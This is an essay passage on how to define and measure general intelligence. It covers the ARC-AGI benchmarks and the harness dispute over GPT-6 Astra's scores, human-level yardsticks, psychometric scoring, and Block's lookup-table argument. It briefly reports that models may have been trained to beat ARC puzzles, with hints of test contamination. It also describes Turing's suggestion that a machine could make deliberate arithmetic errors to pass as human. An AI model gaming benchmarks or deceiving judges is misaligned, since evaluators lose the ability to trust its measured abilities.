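AI systems did poorly on the test for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and large language models made progress only when they began to reason before answering. Critics doubted that these results meant much. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the test "so specific and weird" in Science News, and José Hernández-Orallo suggested that it might only measure how well a model recognises images. Chollet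 had admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. It released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. According to the foundation's technical report on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), developers can defeat both sets of puzzles by having a model generate millions of similar ones, checking the answers automatically and training on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number-to-colour mapping in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

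Chollet had also seen that the format, with its fixed examples and answers marked right or wrong, doesn't show how much information the test-taker needed. In 2019 he suggested letting people and machines ask for new examples and scoring them on how much feedback they used. He called this a more direct measure of intelligence as he had defined it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, applies this idea in 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, build a model of the game, work out what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The games are turn-based so that quick reflexes don't help.

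The score is based on *action efficiency*, the number of moves players need the first time they play a game. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and an AI takes 20, its efficiency is one half, and the foundation squares this to give 25%. An AI that takes 100 moves gets 1%. Later levels count more because beginners sometimes pass the early ones by chance. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

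### GPT-6 Astra and the test software

By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models, its best score was 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer moves per level on average. Its notes on the games included its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves.

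These results contradicted a prediction by the foundation that even an AI that could finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. The prediction still holds for programs that try moves more or less blindly, but leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

The foundation concluded that Astra had matched and surpassed people on its measure of efficiency, but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games, unlike the real world, are small, always respond in the same way to the same move, and have fixed goals. By contrast, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived without giving a definition or a test.

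The best later models have perfect or near-perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November. Several smaller models scored below 6% in October and November, even though one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 78% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with the adapter. The winning entry in the foundation's contest, which requires open-source programs that run offline, scored 72.56%.

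The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had described the problem in July 2026. The official software was discarding the model's reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score without the adapter.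 TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard software. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against that 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replies that he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. There is a good reason to exclude custom software. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had supplied a strategy that suited some games, much as D's designers supplied most of D's skill.

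The adapter seems the better choice for comparing models with people. In Chollet's formalism, a learning system includes an internal state that it updates after every round, so software that wipes the system's reasoning tests a different system. The human players could remember their earlier thinking. The standard harness is more useful for comparing one company's model with another's, and the foundation maintains that a future AGI should be able to succeed under that harness too. The foundation now publishes both scores, labeled separately.

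### Trial and error as the unit

Under Chollet's definition, the less trial and error a system needs to become skilled, the more intelligent it is. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning as a move, so a system can think for an hour before pressing a key without lowering its score. A system that presses keys at random to see what happens scores badly.

But no amount of thinking can reduce the number of moves to zero. Suppose a room has five identical buttons and one of them opens the door. A player who forgets which buttons they have tried needs five presses on average. A player who never repeats a button needs three, and nobody can do better without a clue. So intelligence can improve this kind of efficiency only up to a limit, which depends on how much of the game is hidden from the player.

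ARC-AGI-3 adds a lower ceiling through its scoring, which gives no extra credit for beating the human baseline by more than 15% on any level and caps the total at 100%. The foundation wanted to stop a single lucky shortcut from distorting the results. But two systems with perfect scores could differ widely in efficiency, so the score can't rank systems far above the human level. Raw move counts are more informative until they approach the minimum each game allows.

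Chollet's formula covers any task that a program could present, including imaginary games, so the trials needn't happen in the actual world. Experience is information about the task, whatever its source. The definition depends on the actual world mainly because people decide what the learner should learn and what it may know beforehand.

### Choosing the scope and the starting knowledge

Chollet argues that every definition of general intelligence needs a scope. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems and compares minds with bodies. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die on the surface of Venus and in most of the universe. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points on a flat map, but when psychologists asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than a very simple program. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's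 single scale for all agents and says a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

This position is consistent, but it abandons a self-sufficient definition. It also leaves the list of innate human knowledge open to revision, since Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't settled what people know at birth. The 2019 list includes small numbers, while the list for ARC-AGI-3 omits them and has a separate entry for basic physics.

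Starting knowledge makes learning efficiency harder to measure in language models than in people. Chollet wrote in 2019 that fully measuring a system's priors would generally be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. He also advised against using such a test on an AI system that starts with more knowledge than the test assumes. Astra had trained on a large part of human writing, which must include many descriptions of games and puzzles. In Chollet's formula, relevant knowledge from that training would raise Astra's priors and lower its score, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves. If Astra needs fewer moves than a person, it could therefore be because it learns more efficiently or because it began with more of the answer.

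The foundation responds by making the games hard to prepare for. Its designers avoid making games that resemble existing ones, reject a new game if one short program could solve both it and an earlier one, and make the private games differ in kind from the public ones. Memorised solutions therefore don't work, but general experience of how designers build games probably still helps. The human players had such experience too, since they were adults with decades of learning about the world. So the comparison may be fairer than Chollet's 2019 rules suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

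The result also depends on which resource one counts. At the adapter's price of $18,817 for 55 games, Astra cost about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra needed fewer moves, but the human testers were far more efficient if efficiency is measured by money.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. A system that had learned very slowly and could now cure most diseases would score low on Chollet's measure, yet most people would call it superhuman in medicine. Chollet would answer that they are admiring its skill, and that its designers or its data deserve the credit. That may be right about intelligence, but people who hope for or worry about superhuman AI usually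 care about what it can do, regardless of how it learned.

Chollet accepts that a machine could learn human tasks more efficiently than people, or learn tasks that people can't, and he counts both as intelligence beyond the human level. But his rules for a fair comparison require tasks that both sides can learn to the same standard. A test that follows these rules could show that a machine learns chess or chemistry with less practice than a person, but it couldn't compare them on tasks that no person can learn.

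## Human ability as the yardstick

Chollet uses people as a frame of reference for choosing tasks and starting knowledge. Many definitions of AGI go further and make human performance the threshold a machine must reach. This removes the need to weight possible worlds or choose a body of text, but the definition still has to specify which people and which tasks.

### Turing's game and OpenAI's charter

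In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge often guesses wrong. The judge may raise any subject, so nobody has to write a list of tasks.

A player wins Turing's imitation game by resembling a person, which isn't the same as being intelligent. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since quick and perfect answers would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person. A loss therefore proves little,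 though a win is some evidence of intelligence. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the years. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test, and found that the field has no generally accepted test of AGI.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) groups this definition with similar ideas. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar later suggested testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

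Money is a poor guide to intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and they reject the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. Which work counts as valuable also changes with prices. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic by hand, until calculators made that skill almost worthless. A definition that counts only valuable work can therefore stop counting an ability soon after machines acquire it.

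### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers, among them Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". One side of the grid is generality, which is either narrow or general. The other is performance, for which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists these thresholds:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none |
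| 1: Emerging | about that of an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classifies Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos, and ChatGPT, as of 2023, as an emerging AGI. A general system has to meet the threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

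The grid separates two things that "human-level" combines, but it doesn't include a test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many make a system general, or how to find the human percentiles. These choices can change a system's rating. Suppose a tester picks ten tasks and takes "most" to mean more than half. One system reaches the 99th percentile on six tasks and the 10th on the other four. Another reaches the 80th on all ten. The first would be rated a virtuoso AGI and the second only competent, although nine in ten skilled adults would beat the first at four of the tasks. If the tester required all ten tasks, the second system would rank higher.

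Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, five grades of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), criticizes existing efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with human performance. It proposes a list of mental abilities that an AGI should match.

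### Ten abilities from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues had already taken such a list from psychology. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many tests, see which scores tend to rise and fall together, and treat each cluster as an ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The usual list has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it to ten, leaving out abilities such as smell, touch and bodily coordination because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors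 or limbs.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and adaptation. In the planning example, the test-taker plans a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a friend's dates. In the adaptation test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, which must be inferred from feedback on each attempt.

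| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A tester might check the latter by asking how a draft novel the user shared the day before ended. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for such weaknesses "capability contortions". For example, a model can hold many documents in its working memory because it can't store them for later, or search the web because its own recall is unreliable. They argue that these workarounds make a system look more general than it is.

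The definition is a set of task descriptions, not a fixed collection of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes memorised answers less useful, but two careful graders could give the same system different total scores.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57 is probably well out of date as a guide to leading models. For instance, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unexplained rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, usually in fewer moves than people need.

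Aguilera Briones credits this approach with naming its reference group precisely, and distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed without a conclusion about AI in mind, from the later choices of tests and weights. Those choices affect the score. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

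The theory may not carry over to machines. Its ten categories are clusters in human test scores. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, but GPT-5's scores don't follow that pattern. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that even for people, factor analysis can't show that a single underlying ability causes a cluster, because other causes could produce the same correlations.

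### What an average hides

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general however good its mathematics is. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

M(p) = (the mean of all the sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sᵢ are the scores on the ten abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, and for very negative p it approaches the lowest score.

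GPT-5's scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their ordinary average is 57. Their geometric mean is zero because one score is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of about 15%. Fourati's final measure, the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, is about 23%. The published figures are 16% and 24% because Fourati started from an earlier total of 58.

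The 15% depends heavily on the stand-in for zero. With one hundredth of full marks instead of one millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%, and with one billionth it would be 8%. No memory test could be used to distinguish between these stand-in values. Fourati also points out that the final measure is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. This is weak support, because the two scales are unrelated and there is no reason to expect their percentages to match.

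The objection is sound. In one of Fourati's simulations, GPT-5's score for storing memories rises from 0 to 30. That change might transform what the model could do, but it raises the ordinary average only from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean jumps from 15 to 54. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Full marks in every ability give 100% by either method, so both sides agree on what would count as AGI. For a system that falls short, the ten scores are more informative than any average.

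### Are humans general?

Matching a human amounts to general intelligence only if human intelligence is general. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that it is not. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". In Fast Company's fuller account, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun notes that computers beat people at chess and arithmetic and that many animals beat them at other things. He says that people seem general to themselves because they consider only the problems they can imagine.

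Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, write that Hassabis and Elon Musk argued that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

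Hassabis is right that a mind can be general without doing well in every computable world. The comparison with a Turing machine is less helpful, because although a person with unlimited time and paper could follow any program by hand, a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could run one too, and few people would call the laptop generally intelligent. If "learn anything computable" means learning from data alone, Putnam's diagonal argument rules it out for any learner that a program could imitate, which may well include the brain.

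LeCun's examples have a weakness too, because losing at chess shows only that people aren't the best at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is "actually any good at chess", given that ordinary computers can beat him. But Carlsen can also hold a conversation and learn a new card game, which a chess engine can't do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also separates skill from generality. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general.

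Scientific American reports a better argument against generality from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who says that different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs are common, no mind can be strong in every way at once. Otherwise, the two sides agree on most of the facts. People can learn far more kinds of task than a chess engine can, but far fewer than all possible tasks. The two sides still disagree about how much breadth the word "general" requires.

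### The charge of circularity

Goldfeder and colleagues consider it circular to call humans general, whether the claim is that an ordinary adult can do a wide range of things or that humanity can train specialists for any task. They consider the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues "unnecessarily narrow", and inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general.

The charge of circularity is fair when someone treats human generality as a discovery. It is weaker against a definition that openly adopts humans as a standard. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was defined as the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. The bar was a metre long by definition, but comparing other objects with it still gave useful information about their length. If Hendrycks and colleagues called their subject "human-level AI", the circularity would disappear and every score would stay the same. Goldfeder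 and colleagues expect the reply that this is only a dispute about words. They answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because a field that equates generality with people may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that the comparison with people is meaningless.

"Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is proposed as the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly a system learns. The first half of the definition still compares machines with people, and the second depends on what is useful, which the paper leaves undefined.

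### Which humans, with which tools, on which tasks

Human ability is an imprecise yardstick because people differ so much. The Italian newspaper Il Giornale asks whether "more intelligent than a human" means more intelligent than Einstein or than a television personality. The choice matters even among experts, as shown by Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, according to AGI Society, which is well below those experts. But an expert who got 90% in one of 100 equally large subjects, and nothing in the rest, would score 0.9% on the whole exam. Astra is therefore far below the human level when compared with a different expert in each subject, but far above it when compared with one such expert across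 all of them.

The standard also changes over time. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that secondary-school students now pass calculus courses that would have been beyond people a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think this necessarily makes the students more intelligent, since societies have accumulated knowledge and changed what they teach. A "well-educated adult" of 1700 would therefore be an easier standard to meet in mathematics than one today, though perhaps a harder one in Latin.

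Tools raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a way of disguising a poor memory, though educated adults look things up all the time. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that AGI has come to mean what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. That person can now ask an AI model for help. If the rules allow this, the human baseline improves as models do, and a test of whether a model beats people becomes partly a comparison of the model with itself.

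The choice of tasks has also changed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped physical skills when it became obvious that machines would continue to handle objects poorly. Leaving out the tasks machines do worst makes a definition easier to meet, though there are also good reasons to focus on the mind.

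In a study presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such choices always involve value judgements. They see intelligence as a thick concept, like bravery. They read influential definitions and identified the values behind each one. OpenAI's charter puts paid work above other work. Morris and colleagues had the apparently neutral aim of creating a shared vocabulary, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. But they argued for including tasks that people value for reasons other than money, and left out physical tasks without explaining why, though these are no harder to specify. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard value judgements as a flaw, but they want researchers to state them openly and more people to have a say in them.

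Their reading shows that the choices exist but not that any of them is wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues do explain why they leave out physical skills. But if two people value different abilities, they can't use a definition that depends on those values to settle which of two machines is more intelligent. They can only use it to tell which machine comes closer to the adult the definition is based on.

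### Why the yardstick still works below the human level

Comparing a machine with humans remains very useful when the machine is weaker than people in some respects. Psychologists have spent a century building and standardising tests for people, and a human grader can usually tell whether an answer to an everyday question is right. Even Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject human benchmarks as a goal, accept them as a reference point in early development.

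Comparing models with people also reveals weaknesses that harder tests miss. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and on closely related versions of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Most of the failures came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols. The reference machine in the universal intelligence score would give no special weight to questions like the one about mugs. People notice the failure because they find the task effortless and would expect a system that proves theorems to do it too.

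Human comparisons become less informative once an ability passes the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues award at most 10 points for mathematics, so a model that solves problems no mathematician can solve gets the same score as one that has mastered calculus. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that the first system to reach the median human level across most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them, so a human scale will miss part of its ability from the start. Percentiles also have a ceiling. "Levels of AGI" gives the same rating, level 5, to a system that narrowly beats the best person at every task and to one that outdoes whole research institutes.

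## Defining intelligence by how a system works inside

Percentiles, puzzle scores and perplexity all measure what a system does, but intelligence could instead be defined by how the system does it. Two chess players might choose the same move, one by working out the consequences and the other by remembering it from a book, and most people would say that only the first had thought about the position. If intelligence lies in the process, we might be able to recognise it without choosing tasks, data or a human comparison group.

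The best-known argument that a system's internal process matters is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else. So even if his argument succeeds completely, it doesn't settle how to rank two intelligent systems.

### Block's table

Block first strengthens the view he wants to refute. Turing's test relies on a human judge, who can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words like "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block removes the judge and lets his opponents define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition counts a paralysed person as intelligent, and also a clever person who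 pretends to be stupid.

He then describes a hypothetical machine. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

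The argument has four premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then every machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table is finite, so a machine that uses it is logically possible.
3. This machine has the capacity.
4. This machine is not intelligent.

So intelligence must be something other than the capacity, and Block concludes that it depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. For the fourth premise, he relies on the reader agreeing that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are not evidence of his own brilliance.

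Block allows an intelligent system to work differently from people. He argues that if Martians wrote good journal articles and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them stupid because their minds used different methods. He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up every response in a table. Legg and Hutter's definition allows any process, including table lookup.

### The size of the table

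Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A smaller machine would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of conversations would then depend only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it would still be about 10⁷⁵⁰.

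In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) gets a much larger number by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, using mainly the 10,000 most common words. This allows about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks per turn. McDermott puts the total for 50 exchanges at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but multiplying these figures gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. The table must also store a time for typing each character, because the person it imitates, Aunt Bertha, should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

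No such table could exist in our universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber calculates that the observable universe can hold at most about 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, plausible texts of 670 characters. A table could therefore cover conversations of only about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowers the limit further by accounting for signal travel time, and *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives his result as no more than a few seconds.

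A smaller table might cover just the most likely conversations, so Shieber adds an argument from sampling. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If a tester draws 100 conversations at random, the chance that the machine replies sensibly in three quarters of them is less than about one in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is about one in 10²⁷. A machine that passes must therefore have a general ability, and no table that fits in the universe could supply one.

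Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is making a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let the tapes fit inside a head. Shieber answers that under current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. But he concedes Block's main point, that the machine is conceivable and passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Shieber seems right that a good conversation is excellent evidence against a lookup table, and Block that a definition of intelligence needs something more.

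### Resource limits as part of the definition

One candidate for the missing part is efficiency. The table uses memory in place of thought, and its size grows exponentially, so each extra exchange multiplies it by a fixed factor, 10¹⁵ on Block's figures. A program whose memory use grew with the square of a conversation's length would need only four times as much for a conversation twice as long.

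The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this difference in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The philosopher John Searle had argued that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything, and some critics replied that his argument makes us picture a giant table. A compact program is harder to dismiss, because to explain how something so small could reply to everything, we would have to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. On this view, two programs could give identical replies and only the efficient one would be intelligent, because of its efficiency. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position". He argues more modestly that because a finite table could pass Turing's test in principle, anyone who thinks computers could never pass it has to argue about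 computing resources.

Shieber's definition does include a storage limit, counting an agent as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Since any one machine has a fixed amount of storage, Shieber restates this as a requirement that the agent handle conversations at least roughly as long as the logarithm of its storage. For example, a machine with 10¹⁵ bits of storage, or about 125 terabytes, could hold a complete table of conversations of at most about 50 characters of English. If it can handle any conversation of several pages, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

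Block had anticipated a version of this. He points out that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted his conclusion, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also poses a dilemma. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes, some version of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human brains may also just postpone it. The dilemma has less force against Shieber's restated version, because a brain with 10¹⁴ connections and ten bits for each would also hold 10¹⁵ bits, yet people manage conversations far longer than 50 characters.

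Block's other counterexample is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would type. It repeats the same kind of calculation, so the resources it needs don't grow explosively, but Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent. Few people will find this claim as obvious as the one about the table. Shieber reports that Block said in 2002 that the claim about the computer goes too far.

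A resource limit therefore repairs the definition quite well, but the definition still depends on performance, because somebody has to judge whether the agent's replies are sensible. The limit also only separates agents that pass from agents that fail. To rank two agents that both pass, we would need to compare the quality of their replies, the resources they use, or some combination of the two, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh them.

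### What makes a process intelligent?

McDermott disputes the fourth premise. A standard procedure can turn a program that calculates squares into a table of answers. Given a program that modelled a whole human mind, a similar procedure could run through every conversation and store the replies, without a team of writers. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too, because the table is just an optimised version of the program.

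This is doubtful. A list of squares doesn't multiply, because the multiplying happened when someone compiled the list, and the thinking behind the table may likewise have happened before the judge arrived. But McDermott is right that the toaster comparison draws attention to the tiny lookup program and away from the table, which has too many entries to fit in the universe. Nobody has reliable intuitions about an object that large. The fourth premise is plausible but less certain than Block suggests.

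Even if we accept Block's argument, we still need to know which processes are intelligent. Block says that the table lacks "richness" of processing, perhaps something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more. But both of these processes are named for their results, since learning makes a system better at something and problem solving solves problems. A critic can therefore say that we call a process intelligent only because of what it achieves, and that looking things up seems stupid because it fails when the prepared answers run out, as the table's do after an hour, while Aunt Bertha can go on talking.

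Block replies that people would eventually fail too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, and that a large enough table could pass a test of any given length. But any particular table would still fail a long enough test. So the critic can explain our low opinion of the table by what it would do in other circumstances, though not by any one set of results.

Block also suggests that "intelligence" may refer to whatever kind of processing goes on in people, provided it meets some minimum standard, much as "tiger" refers to whatever kind of animal people were pointing at. He accepts that, on a simpler version with no minimum, he should admit that his table is intelligent if humans turned out to work like it. Both versions rely on examples from the actual world and again measure intelligence against humans, this time by their internal processing.

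*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) proposes a more general basis, the mechanism of computation itself, arguing that behaviour can vary without limit. It covers digital, analogue and quantum computation, which in principle all have the same computational power. It suggests, as a direction for research, that they contribute to intelligence in different ways. If their power is the same, though, the difference must lie in something like speed or efficiency, and we would again have to ask what purpose that serves.

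### Software without a body

Other researchers doubt that a program has any intelligence of its own. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, compares the idea of intelligent software to René Descartes's theory that an immaterial mind steers a physical body. Software is only a state of hardware, and what it does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The same eight bits, 01000001, can stand for the letter A or the number 65, depending on the program that reads them.

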